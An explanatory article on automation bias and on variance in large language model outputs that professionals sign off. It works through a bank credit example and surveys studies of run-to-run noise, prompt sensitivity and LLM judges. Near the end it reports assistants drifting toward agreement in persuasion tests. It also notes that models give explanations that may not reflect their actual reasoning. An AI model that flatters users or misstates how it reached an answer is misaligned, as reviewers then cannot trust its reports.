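# Automation bias and compounding variance when professionals sign off AI analysis

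## What happens when a professional signs off an AI's analysis?

In sign-off, a named person accepts responsibility for a conclusion that an artificial intelligence (AI) system wholly or partly produced. Doctors sign reports that software drafted from scans, auditors sign working papers, and lawyers sign briefs. The client, court or regulator then treats the conclusion as the signer's own. This practice relies on the signer noticing a wrong conclusion, but research on automation gives reason to doubt that they will. People tend to accept an automated system's output without enough checking, even against contrary evidence, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. An AI system's answer to the same question can also change from run to run, so a reviewer who accepts whatever it produces will sign different conclusions depending on chance.

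Large language models (LLMs) now do much of this drafting. An LLM is an AI model trained on large amounts of text so that it can write, translate, summarise and do other language tasks. It builds an answer one word or word fragment at a time, usually choosing each at random from the likely ones, which is one reason two answers to the same question can differ.

A credit officer at a bank might have to report the expected loss on a portfolio of business loans, which is the amount the bank should expect to lose because some borrowers will not repay. The usual method is to multiply each loan's probability of default by the amount owed and by the share the bank would fail to recover, then add up the results. All three inputs require judgment. An LLM reads the loan files and drafts a memo that explains its assumptions and gives a final figure, say $53 million. The officer reads the memo, changes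 what she thinks is wrong, and signs it. The bank then sets money aside based on the signed figure, and nobody who uses the figure later can tell how much of it came from her.

The officer could rebuild the estimate from the files, but that would use up the hours the AI was supposed to save. More often, a reviewer reads the draft for plausibility and looks up a few points. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) defines a "human in the loop" as someone who keeps decision-making authority by reviewing and approving a system's actions before they happen. The officer fits that definition whether she reads the draft thoroughly or lightly.

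### Automation bias

The term "automation bias" comes from aviation. By the 1990s flight computers were calculating fuel-efficient paths, navigating and diagnosing faults, and psychologists working with NASA began to study what pilots did when the computers failed. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of "glass cockpits", where screens replace most of the dials, fly scenarios in which they could make automation-related errors. They applied the term to errors people make when they use automated cues as a mental shortcut instead of actively seeking and weighing information. Bengio and colleagues define it similarly in their report, as relying too much on automated outputs and discounting information that contradicts them.

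The aviation researchers distinguished two kinds of error, and the distinction is still used. A commission error is acting on the system's wrong advice. Suppose the memo subtracts $6 million from the expected loss because a parent company guarantees one of the loans, but a letter in the file shows that the guarantee lapsed last year. If the officer signs off the memo's figure, she makes a commission error, whether she never opened the letter or read it and trusted the memo anyway. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. Suppose the largest loan is secured on a shopping centre, the valuation is five years old, and half the shops are now empty. The memo does not flag the valuation, so the officer does not look at it.

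*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on this research, describes an experiment that measured both errors. Eighty undergraduates each completed eight simulated flights, in which they tracked a target, watched gauges and responded to 100 events. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told this group that the aid could fail but the gauges never did. The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong directive on six others.

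Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aided group also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives, although accurate gauges were on the same screen. Nearly a quarter of the group followed all six, and only one student followed none. Excessive faith in the aid does not explain this, because the students estimated its reliability at about 81% when it was 94%.

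Even so, the aided group did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68. The aid led to about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events where it worked and about 6 fewer on the 12 where it failed. At those rates, it would have stopped improving overall results once it failed on roughly one event in five, though the students might have behaved differently with a less reliable aid. The finding that automation bias and a net benefit from automation can occur together also applies to a credit officer who has an afternoon to review a file, but the error rates do not, because the students were doing a simple task with seconds to respond.

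People can also rely on automation too little. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley called overreliance "misuse", which leads to failures of monitoring and biased decisions, and called the neglect or underuse of automation "disuse". *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes a case of each. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit. Parasuraman and Riley trace disuse mostly to false alarms, which become common when designers ignore how rare the real problem is. If the memo marks forty loans as doubtful every quarter and two of them turn out badly, the officer will probably stop reading the marks. Whether she is wrong to defer to the AI therefore depends on how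 good it is and how good she would be without it.

### Bias and noise

In statistics "bias" has another meaning. It is the average error, the part that stays when many judgments are averaged. Noise is unwanted variation between judgments that should be the same. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman explained the relation between the two to Nesterak, in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*: the mean squared error equals bias squared plus noise squared. Noise here is the standard deviation of the judgments, and its square is their variance, so the identity reads:

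**mean squared error = bias² + variance**

Suppose the right figure for the portfolio, based on the files, is $50 million, and the bank has the AI draft the memo five times from the same materials.

| Draft ($ million) | Error (draft − 50) | Error squared | Distance from the mean (draft − 53) | Distance squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47 | −3 | 9 | −6 | 36 |
| 51 | +1 | 1 | −2 | 4 |
| 53 | +3 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
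| 55 | +5 | 25 | +2 | 4 |
| 59 | +9 | 81 | +6 | 36 |
| **Average: 53** | **+3** | **25** | **0** | **16** |

The drafts average $53 million, so the bias is +3 and its square is 9. Adding the variance, 16, gives the mean squared error, 25. The mean squared error equals the squared bias plus the variance for any set of numbers. Each error is the bias plus that draft's distance from the mean, so squaring it gives the squared bias, the squared distance, and a cross term of twice the bias times the distance. The distances average to zero, so the cross term does too.

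Removing all the bias from these drafts would reduce the mean squared error to 16, and removing all the noise would reduce it to 9. Averaging the five drafts removes the noise among them but leaves the estimate $3 million too high. Mean squared error treats an overestimate and an underestimate of the same size as equally bad, which may not suit a bank worried about running short of reserves.

In practice the officer sees only one draft. If it is the first, the bank sets aside $3 million too little. If it is the last, the bank sets aside $9 million too much. Neither figure looks odd by itself. Kahneman made the same point about human judgment to Nesterak, saying that bias can sometimes be recognised in a single decision but noise shows up only in a set of them. His remedy was the "noise audit", in which an organisation gives the same realistic case to several people who do the same job and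 compares their answers. The spread of the answers is enough to show the noise, so nobody needs to know the correct one. At one insurance company, executives expected their underwriters to differ by about 10%, but the audit found a difference of about 55%.

Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein set out the human side of this in their book *Noise* (2021). They call the variation between people who judge the same case "system noise" and divide it into parts, which *Shutting Out Noise and Understanding Artificial Intelligence*, a review in the *Michigan Law Review*, lays out with criminal judges as the example:

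- **Level noise** is the difference between individuals' average judgments. One judge is lenient across the board and another severe. At the bank, one officer's loss estimates run $4 million above her colleagues' on every portfolio.
- **Pattern noise** is variation in how an individual responds to particular cases. A judge of average severity may be unusually hard on one type of crime, and an officer may be strict about restaurants and relaxed about shipping.
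- **Occasion noise** comes from whatever is going on at the moment of judgment, such as mood or weather. strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* gives the example of a radiologist who reads the same mammogram differently on different days.

In the book, occasion noise is a component of pattern noise, though summaries often list the three kinds of noise side by side. The other component of pattern noise is stable, meaning that a judge would show it again next month, and it is the larger of the two.

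### Model noise and context noise

The book describes mechanical decision-making, in which rules leave no room for discretion, as free from noise, and recommends it partly for that reason. The *Michigan Law Review* piece objects to extending this reasoning to AI. A hand-written rule returns the same result every time, but a machine-learning model learns its rules from human-produced data, including the noise in it, and chance in training can produce different models from the same data. The piece accepts that a trained model may at least be consistent, in which case it might replace noise with bias. LLMs often lack that consistency, because a single trained model can answer the same question in several ways.

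Two kinds of variation matter for sign-off. Model noise is variation in the AI's answer when someone resubmits the same question and materials to the same model, another version of it or a different model. The five drafts in the table are an example. Context noise is variation that comes from wording, order, irrelevant facts or earlier conversation, none of which should change the answer. It would be context noise if the memo's figure moved from $51 million to $56 million because the officer asked for "likely losses" where a colleague asked for "expected losses", or because the files arrived in reverse order.

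Both labels are working definitions, and the research literature has no settled vocabulary. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), which studies LLMs that grade other models' answers, refers to instability and run-to-run volatility. It finds that the share of verdicts that flip on a re-run ranges from 0.13% for one model to 9.71% for another. *MARO* (2026), a paper on question answering over Korean policy reports, uses "run-to-run variance" and notes that outputs vary even under settings meant to be deterministic. *STALE* (2026), which tests the memory of AI agents, names several possible causes: random word choice, effects on the provider's servers, the batching of many users' requests, and differences in how providers implement a model.

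Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, uses "prediction noise" for the variation in a model's answers to a given question. He separates it from "data noise", which comes from testing a model on one sample of questions rather than another equally suitable one. He writes that someone who cares only about a specific set of questions needs to measure only the prediction noise. This applies to the officer, who has one portfolio to review. Wang also observes that people cannot completely forget their previous thoughts, so nobody can get a second, independent judgment from the same person. This makes the officer's occasion noise hard to measure, whereas the bank can measure the AI's just by running it again.

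Wang's term covers more than model noise, because he also counts variation from prompt formatting, which belongs under context noise. Context noise is usually called "prompt sensitivity". In *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026) show why the two need separating. They imagine two LLMs that compare two answers, A and B, and each choose A half the time. The first picks at random each time, whatever the wording. The second always gives the same verdict for a given wording, with half the wordings producing A and half B. The two look identical on average. Repeating the question with the same wording reveals the first LLM's inconsistency, but the second looks perfectly reliable until someone rephrases the question.

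Reducing one kind of variation can leave the other in place or make it worse. Feng and colleagues lowered the "temperature", which controls how random the word choice is, from 1 to 0 in the model Qwen3.6. The chance that two identical calls disagreed fell from about 35% to under 1%, but their measure of dependence on wording rose nearly fivefold. A bank that sets the temperature to zero and gets the same $53 million every time still knows little about what it would have got by wording the request differently.

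Whether an effect of context counts as noise or bias depends on what is being compared. Kahneman gave The Conversation the example of a fingerprint analyst who calls the same print a match one day and inconclusive another. If the analyst has only the print to look at, the inconsistency is noise. If the analyst changed the verdict after hearing about ballistics evidence, Kahneman called it bias, because the information pushed the judgment in a particular direction. An irrelevant remark in a loan file can likewise push the AI's figure predictably upward. Across many files, only some of which contain such a remark, the same push appears as noise, because estimates that should have agreed differ.

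### What a signature depends on

Judging the officer's sign-off requires knowing how much the AI's figure varies, how far she defers to it, and how often she catches it when it is wrong. Re-running and rewording the request shows how much the figure varies.

Her deference can be expressed as a weight, *w*, which runs from 0 if she signs her own view to 1 if she signs the AI's:

**signed figure = (1 − *w*) × own view + *w* × AI's figure**

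If she would have said $46 million on her own, the AI's draft says $54 million and she signs $52 million, she has moved $6 million of the $8 million between the two estimates, so *w* is 0.75. A related quantity, pass-through, is the share of an arbitrary change in the AI's answer that appears in the signed conclusion. If another run had produced $58 million, she would have signed $55 million at the same weight, and $3 million of the $4 million change would have passed through. Pass-through equals *w* here because her own view stayed at $46 million. If she forms a view only after reading the draft, the draft has already influenced it, and more of the change will pass through than *w* suggests. Some organisations therefore have reviewers record their own judgment before they see the AI's, a form of what psychologists call cognitive forcing, which makes the reviewer think first.

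The catch rate is the share of the AI's wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects. If 20 memos contain a material error and the officer corrects 8, her catch rate is 40%. Researchers can seldom measure this rate in ordinary work, because somebody has to know which memos were wrong, so experimenters plant the errors themselves. A high catch rate does not guarantee low pass-through. The officer may catch every lapsed guarantee and still sign off on $51 million or $55 million depending on which draft she received, because both figures are defensible and neither counts as an error.

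The variation may not end with her signature. Next quarter the AI will read the signed figure in the file and may start from it. The officer may then compare the new draft with the old figure and be reassured that they are close. Compounding variance is the growth in the spread of signed conclusions when variations add up, reinforce one another or persist through several steps.

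## How much does an AI's answer change when the same question is asked again?

If the bank gives the same AI the same loan files and the same request twice, the second memo will probably differ from the first. The differences come partly from settings the bank controls and partly from the company that runs the model.

### Where the variation comes from

An LLM scores every word or word fragment in its vocabulary on how well it would continue the text so far. Software turns the scores into probabilities and uses them to draw one candidate at random. A candidate with score *s* gets a probability proportional to exp(*s*/*T*), where *T* is the temperature. Suppose the memo has reached "the guarantee is" and only two words are possible at a temperature of 1, "valid" at 60% and "doubtful" at 40%. Halving the temperature squares the ratio between them, changing the probabilities to about 69% and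 31%. At a temperature of zero, the software always takes "valid". The model then continues from the chosen word, so after "doubtful" it will probably explain the doubt and leave the $6 million in the expected loss.

Answers often vary even at zero temperature, the setting that should make them repeatable. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the AI company Thinking Machines traces this variation to rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With three significant digits, 1,230 + 4 rounds back to 1,230, and so does adding another 4. Adding the two fours first gives 8, and 1,230 + 8 rounds to 1,240. A server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how it splits up its sums. The model's scores for candidate words in the officer's memo therefore depend very slightly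 on how busy the service is. This usually makes no difference, but when two words are nearly tied, it can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the memo then continues from that word.

Thinking Machines sent one prompt to a model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different responses. After its engineers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer changed the order of addition, all 1,000 responses were identical. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) adopts the same explanation and describes a similar fix for SGLang, a program for running LLMs. A bank that runs its own model could apply such a fix, but one that buys access to a model depends on the provider to do so.

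The model that Feng and colleagues tested was almost perfectly repeatable at temperature zero, but it only had to choose between two answers. An AI agent, an LLM that works through a task in many steps using tools such as search or a programming environment, has far more chances to diverge. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times each on 500 programming tasks. Across their set-ups, the gap in success rate between an agent's best and worst run was 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature to zero did not shrink the spread, and it cut one model's success rate from 31.4% to 20.4%.

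The runs usually split within the first few percent of the text, and the agents then pursued different solutions. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) likewise reports that 60% of first divergences occurred within the first two steps. An agent that opens the shopping-centre valuation first may build its whole memo around property prices, while one that opens the guarantee first may never reach the valuation. How soon runs split depends heavily on the model. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), a Llama model's runs had diverged by the second step on 50.5% of tasks, compared with 4–6% for Claude and GPT-5. Llama was right on 71.7% of the tasks where its runs split early and 85.8% of those where they split late, though harder tasks may cause both early splits and wrong answers.

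The model itself can also change between quarters. Providers develop their systems privately, and a customer who sends the same request under the same product name may reach an altered model. Fixing the random seed, the number that determines the sequence of random draws, doesn't prevent this because, as Wang points out, it works only on exactly the same model. If the expected loss rises by $4 million, the officer can't tell whether the loans or the software changed unless she reruns last quarter's files.

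### Measuring it

The basic method is to submit each question several times and separate two kinds of variation in the answers. Suppose the AI repeatedly estimates the probability of default for three loans, and its estimates for each loan are split equally between two values.

| Loan | Lower figure (%) | Higher figure (%) | Mean | Variance within the loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
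| B | 5 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| C | 7 | 11 | 9 | 4 |
| **Average** | | | **6** | **2** |

The three means, 3, 6 and 9, have a variance of 6. The six figures taken together have a variance of 8. The law of total variance, which Wang applies to LLM tests, guarantees that the parts add up:

**total variance = variance between question means + average variance within questions**

The 6 comes from differences between the loans, or at least in how the AI rates them, and the bank wants the AI to tell loans apart. The 2 is model noise, which is a quarter of the total here. Its square root, about 1.4 percentage points, is the typical distance of a single run from the AI's average for that loan.

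*Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) reports how much of the variance in three recent models' answers came from differences between runs. In each of ten runs, every model predicted 340 survey respondents' answers to two questions. Differences between runs accounted for about 40% of the variance on one question and 23% on the other for GPT-5.4-mini, but only 2–3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. Model noise is therefore large in some current models and close to negligible in others, at least for short answers.

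A few runs can fail to show that an AI's answer varies. If an AI gives a different conclusion one time in ten, there is a 59% chance that five runs will all agree, a 12% chance that 20 will and a 4% chance that 30 will. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) tests 11 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on risk prediction and uses 30 runs.

Average scores can also hide this variation, because ups and downs on individual questions largely cancel out. One of the agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 34.4% of tasks on average, with a standard deviation between runs of only 1.5 points. Over five attempts, it solved 52.9% of the tasks at least once and 15.5% every time, so its success on about 37% of the tasks depended on the run. A vendor could truthfully report a steady score for this agent, but whether a professional got a correct answer to a single question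 could still depend on chance.

### Law and medicine

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, took 500 decisions of US federal appeals courts in which one judge on the panel dissented. They condensed each into the facts, the best arguments for each side and the question of who should win. They asked three 2024 models each question 20 times, at temperature zero. Claude 3.5 named different winners on different runs for 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o for 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 for 50.4%.

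These percentages count a question as unstable if even one run in 20 disagreed. With a split of 19 to 1, two runs picked at random disagree only 10% of the time, and with a split of 14 to 6 they disagree 44% of the time. Many of GPT-4o's and Gemini's unstable questions were close to unanimous, so two lawyers who each asked once would get opposite answers much less often than these percentages suggest. The questions were also deliberately hard. But when a legal expert read pairs of answers that reached opposite results, the expert found none of the analysis unsound, because the model had weighed the same interests differently. A lawyer checking either answer for mistakes would therefore have none to find.

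Answers to easier tasks vary less. National Law Review's *Same Question, Different Answers* (2025) ran legal tasks 1,000 times each on four models, about 12,000 tests in all, with settings meant to maximise consistency. It counted two answers as consistent only if both the reasoning and the outcome matched. The ranges in the table run from the least to the most consistent model.

| Type of task | Complex version | Simpler version |
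|---|---|---|
| Legal knowledge (multiple choice) | 97–100% | 97–100% |
| Analysis of new facts | 17–61% | 62–92% |
| Research with citations | below 26% | 21–75% |

The complex versions had more and longer subtasks, which explains some of the drop. If an answer has five parts and each comes out the usual way 90% of the time, independently of the others, all five will do so only 59% of the time. Consistency also depends on the kind of question. In *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026), a DeepSeek model answered the same 44 questions about one research paper eight times. Similarity between runs scored 0.92 for factual questions and 0.55 for questions that called for an explanation. Professionals mostly want AI for the second kind. A credit officer, for example, can look up the size of a loan but needs help judging whether the borrower will repay it.

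*Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios* (Landon, Savage and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on four short cases that hospital doctors often face and that have no single correct answer. Each model answered each case in five separate sessions. The models disagreed on every case, and split evenly on whether to restart blood thinners after a gastrointestinal bleed and whether to discharge a patient whose kidney test had worsened slightly. Some models also changed their own recommendation in two of the five sessions. Writing for Penn LDI, a health economics institute, the researchers said that six clinicians would probably have disagreed too, and that the changes within a model surprised them more. Four cases and five sessions are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that a doctor who asks once may get advice that the same model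 would reverse in another session.

### Differences between models

Switching models usually changes the answer more than asking the same model again. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, used LLMs to grade other models' answers from 0 to 1. One grader, GPT-4o Mini, scored the same answers ten times at temperature zero with a fixed seed, and the standard deviation between runs was 0.043 to 0.054. Three graders from different companies also scored 200 answers for each measure, and the standard deviation between graders was 0.100 to 0.221, two to four times as large.

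Much of that gap was systematic. GPT-4o Mini gave the lowest of the three scores for faithfulness to the source 90% of the time, because it required causal links to be stated explicitly, while Llama accepted inferred ones. Kahneman calls this kind of consistent difference between judges level noise. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) also finds large differences between models. When 47 professionals rated ten models' answers to 62 questions against expert references, the choice of model accounted for over half the variance in the scores.

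*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* compares the run-to-run consistency of six models. On one of its two measures, the differences between models were not statistically significant, while ambiguous instructions lowered consistency from 0.72 to 0.52.

A bank that uses a single model never sees the variation between models. If that model is lenient about shipping loans, every officer's draft will be as well. This leniency would be part of the noise across the industry, but within the bank it is a bias that becomes visible when the bank changes supplier.

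### Repeated data analyses

Agents that analyse data make many choices that the final report may not mention, such as which records to drop. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) gave six models a task suited to a junior analyst. The models had to combine 12 years of public appointment records from New Brunswick, identify reappointments, and estimate how the reappointment rate varied with the number of appointments. Over 480 attempts, the estimated slope varied in size and sign, including between runs with identical settings. Most runs, like the human analysis, found no significant relationship, but a few would have supported the opposite conclusion. The differences arose mostly in data preparation. For instance, the order in which the code sorted records with the same date determined which one counted as the first appointment.

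Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, ran 4,946 analyses of three datasets with four models and had another AI screen out the invalid ones. The remaining 3,303 still disagreed. For example, some found that people who watch more television news hold less consistent political views, while others found the opposite. The researchers deliberately varied how the request described the hypothesis, so some of this disagreement is context noise, which the next section covers.

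Such disagreements can come from only a few choices. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, had 150 Claude agents test six hypotheses about trading in a large US stock fund. On the trend in trading volume, the middle half of the estimates spanned 10.7 percentage points a year. Whether an agent measured volume in dollars or in shares explained 95% of the variance, and among agents that made the same choice, the middle half spanned at most 0.25 points. Both measures are legitimate, but someone who reads only one report would see a precise estimate and might not realise that the other measure gives a very different one.

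### Compared with people

Human professionals also disagree a great deal. Underwriters in Kahneman's noise audit differed by 55%. The National Law Review article cites a study of US federal judges in 1986–87, where the average sentences of two typical judges differed by about 17%, or 4.9 months. When 29 research teams analysed the same data on whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players, 20 found a significant effect and 9 did not.

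These figures measure differences between people, so the equivalent for AI is the difference between models, where AI has no obvious advantage. Gao and Xiao come closest to a direct test, because they copied the design of an earlier study in which 164 human teams tested hypotheses about financial markets. Their agents' disagreements came from the same kinds of choices as the human teams', but the agents used a narrower set of methods. Repeated runs of one model correspond to one person's occasion noise. On short, well-defined questions, the best current models vary so little that they are probably more consistent than most people. It is unclear whether this holds for open-ended analysis, since none of the repeat-run studies in law or medicine gave the same cases to professionals under the same conditions.

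The National Law Review article also argues that human inconsistency follows recognisable patterns, such as fatigue, while an AI's is random. Server load is one cause of the AI's inconsistency, but the user cannot see it. A manager can avoid scheduling difficult reviews for Friday afternoon but cannot plan around a busy server in the same way.

### Stable and wrong

Repeating a question measures the variance of an AI's answers but not their bias. In *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026), the model Luna Decisions gave identical answers in all three runs to every question it completed. Its accuracy was 89.08% each time, and it got the same questions wrong on every run, roughly one in nine. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026) gives examples of how such repeated errors occur,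 including models that consistently misread restrictive wording.

The gap between consistency and accuracy is clearer in the legal questions. Claude 3.5 picked the same winner all 20 times on 447 of the 500 questions, but its answers matched the court's decision only 52.9% of the time, barely better than chance. The judges had split on these cases, so a mismatch is not always a mistake, but the model's consistency clearly did not come from an ability to predict the court's rulings.

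Lowering the temperature can produce this steadiness artificially. A model that answers a question correctly on 60% of runs may become right every time or wrong every time if it always picks the most likely words. On a test of reasoning about computer code, Wang found that the total noise was about the same at temperatures of 0.2 and 0.8, but most of it came from differences between runs on the same question at 0.8 and from differences between questions at 0.2.

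Agreement between separate agents can be just as uninformative. After Gao and Xiao showed their 150 agents the five top-rated reports, the spread of estimates narrowed sharply, largely because the agents copied the reports' methods.

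## How much does the answer change with details that should not matter?

The top-rated reports influenced Gao and Xiao's agents because an LLM's output depends on all the text it is given. A professional's request usually contains more than a question and the relevant evidence, so context noise can come from at least six sources.

| Source | How it might arise at the bank |
|---|---|
| Wording | One officer asks the AI to reason strictly from the figures, and another asks for its expert judgment |
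| Order | The weakest loan comes first in the file instead of last |
| Irrelevant facts | A loan file mentions the owner's favourite football team |
| Retrieved documents | The AI's search turns up a news story about another company with a similar name |
| Earlier conversation | The officer discussed an unrelated bankruptcy earlier in the same chat |
| The reviewer's view or pressure | The officer writes that she expects about $46 million |

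Researchers have studied some of these details much more than others. *MARO* cites evidence that the order of answers affects how LLMs compare them. It also cites a study in which information attached to a text shifted the model's verdicts, usually without any mention of this in its output. Retrieved documents carry such information too, so an officer can't rely on the memo's explanation to show what influenced the figure.

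Nanyang Technological University's *Why AI Still Makes Unpredictable Decisions* summarises a study that gave people and LLMs the same decision tasks. The LLMs' answers varied much less than people's when the scenario was identical, but often shifted more when minor details changed. Such a shift is a fault only if those details should not have mattered.

### A test for irrelevant context

A practical test is whether competent professionals would agree that the detail should change the answer. They should decide before they see how the AI's answer changed, because a fluent explanation can make almost any detail seem relevant.

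If the bank's loan files arrive in reverse order, no credit officer would expect a different loss, so any change in the AI's figure beyond ordinary run-to-run variation is noise. If someone adds the letter showing that the parent company's guarantee has lapsed, every officer would expect the loss to rise by about $6 million. An AI whose figure doesn't change after that has missed evidence, so low sensitivity isn't good in itself.

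It is harder to judge which details should matter when the AI is applying rules. Suppose it finds that a loan breaches the bank's limit on property lending when it sees only that rule, but finds no breach when it sees the whole lending policy. Lawyers would not automatically call this noise, because under the "Whole-Text Canon" a text must be read as a whole. If another clause exempts loans with a guarantee, and this loan has one, the second answer is right. If nothing else in the policy bears on the limit, the change is noise. But competent people might disagree about whether a clause requiring officers to be flexible with long-standing customers softens the limit. In that case the test can't show whether the change is noise, but it does reveal an ambiguity that the bank should settle itself instead of leaving it to the AI.

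### Rules judged alone and together

*Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem et al., 2026) measured how often an LLM's verdict on one rule changes when it can also see other rules. Six LLMs judged 500 exchanges between a user and an AI assistant against 57 rules, adapted from those OpenAI publishes for its own models. Each LLM applied every rule alone and also with the whole set in view. Depending on the model, verdicts differed between the two settings by a statistically significant amount for 65–79% of the rules. In almost all of these cases, the model was more lenient when it saw the whole set.

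In one exchange, a parent asked whether melatonin was safe for a ten-year-old. The assistant called it generally safe and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged this reply as breaking the rule against giving regulated advice when it was given only that rule, but flagged no violation when it was given all 57 rules.

Another example from Liao and colleagues is closer to the hard case. An assistant told someone who felt "a bit buzzed" to take over from a drunker driver. With only the relevant rule, GPT-OSS-120B judged that this advice could encourage illegal behaviour, but with the full set of rules it judged that the advice encouraged safe behaviour. The full set includes a rule that assistants should try to prevent imminent harm, so some professionals might defend the second verdict. But the quoted reasoning doesn't mention that rule, so we can't tell whether the model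 took it into account.

The researchers also compared verdicts on the rule set as a whole, counting it as broken if any single rule was. The verdict with all the rules in view differed from the combined separate verdicts in roughly 10–30% of exchanges when there were two rules, and in 40–80% when there were 57. Some of this increase would happen without any leniency, because each separate check adds another chance of a false flag. If a model wrongly flagged each rule 1% of the time, independently, 57 checks would produce at least one false flag 44% of the time. Comparing verdicts on individual rules avoids this problem and still shows the leniency.

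Many of the largest shifts involved style, such as being concise, but some models also became more lenient about the rule on preventing imminent harm. Requiring the models to go through the rules one by one made three more consistent and two less consistent. An auditor who pastes in a whole accounting standard may therefore get a milder verdict than one who pastes in only the relevant paragraph, and asking for a rule-by-rule check may not help.

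### Irrelevant facts and framing

In *Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry*, Panda, Bose and Joshi (2026) tested whether irrelevant facts change a language model's estimate of a patient's risk of hospitalisation. They created 50 synthetic patients with 15 relevant features each, such as a diagnosis, a depression score and hours of sleep. They then added up to 50 irrelevant facts in batches of five, including eye colour and whether the patient liked chocolate. Four models scored every version under four framings: a neutral request, one that demanded causal logic, one that stressed the human consequences, and one that asked for an expert's clinical judgment. They ran each combination five times, which produced 44,000 scores.

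The researchers averaged the five scores for each version and measured how far that average was from the average for the same patient without the added facts. Chance alone would produce some distance even if the added facts had no effect. If single scores varied with a standard deviation of 4 points, two averages of five would typically differ by about 2 points. A distance that grows as facts accumulate would be stronger evidence that the facts affect the scores.

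The distance grew, at the usual 5% significance level, in 10 of the 16 combinations of model and framing. Eight of these also met the stricter threshold the researchers set because they ran many tests. The effect appeared under all four framings for GPT-4o mini but only one for Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the abstract overstates the result by reporting it for all models and prompts. Significance tests also don't measure how many hospital admissions would change.

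The largest shift came with the first five facts, and Panda and colleagues conclude that even a little irrelevant information can make the scores unreliable. That shift is weaker evidence for their conclusion than it looks. The distance is zero by definition before any facts are added, so all the chance variation enters at the first step.

On average, scores were least stable under the logical framing and most stable under the clinical one. The logical framing required the contributions of individual features to add up exactly, which may have led the models to give every fact a weight. In some explanations, the models added 0.5 to the risk for having a driving licence and subtracted 0.5 for being bilingual, and gave clinical-sounding reasons for both. These explanations may not reflect how the models reached their scores.

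Not every added fact was clearly irrelevant. The list included exercise and relationship status, which a psychiatrist could reasonably consider when judging whether someone can manage at home. Some of the change in the answers may therefore have been appropriate. Eye colour is much more clearly irrelevant, but the audit added facts in random batches, so its main results don't separate the effect of eye colour from that of facts like exercise.

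### Typing errors

Spelling mistakes are a cleaner test because they change how a text looks but not what it is about. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (Ryu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used 3,822 short texts about which of two people fitted a description, such as lacking stamina. Four LLMs judged whether each text supported the first person, the second or neither. The researchers then added typing errors or informal spelling, or removed punctuation, and compared each model's new verdict with its verdict on the clean text.

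The table shows the results when about three in ten words had typing errors. The last two columns give the number of changes from "neither" to one of the two people, and the number of changes in the other direction.

| Model | Release | Verdicts that changed | From "neither" to a person | From a person to "neither" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | June 2026 | 1.2% | 31 | 9 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 1.7% | 30 | 24 |
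| Qwen3 8B | April 2025 | 4.0% | 112 | 20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 10.7% | 240 | 2 |

The steadiest model changed about a ninth as many verdicts as the weakest, which would be about 12 instead of 107 on 1,000 similar texts. The two 2026 models were the steadiest, but four models are too few to separate the effect of age from that of size or training.

The errors also made the weaker models choose "neither" less often. Ryu and colleagues suggest that a model must take in the whole text to conclude that it supports neither person, whereas a surviving fragment can be enough to pick one. They didn't check whether human readers would still understand the damaged texts the same way, but a careful reader who found a text harder to understand would probably choose "neither" more often. A fraud investigator who gives such a model badly scanned letters might therefore get more accusations than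 from clean copies, which would be a bias in the statistical sense.

### Earlier conversation

Professionals often reach a conclusion with an AI over several exchanges, and each reply becomes part of the context for the next. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026) tested 13 AI assistants in such exchanges on 38 claims, mostly contested ones, such as whether Brazil should create a wealth tax. One LLM played a user and talked to the assistant for five turns. A second LLM classified the assistant's final reply as agreeing, disagreeing, neutral or a refusal.

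When the researchers ran 148 conversations twice with identical settings, the classification matched in only 79.1% of them. Using a different LLM as the user lowered the average match only to about 73%. Rewording the instructions to the classifying LLM left 92% of its verdicts unchanged. Most of the variation therefore came from the conversation itself. The two sides happened to say different things in each run, and their later replies built on those differences, which is how run-to-run variation early in a conversation becomes context noise later.

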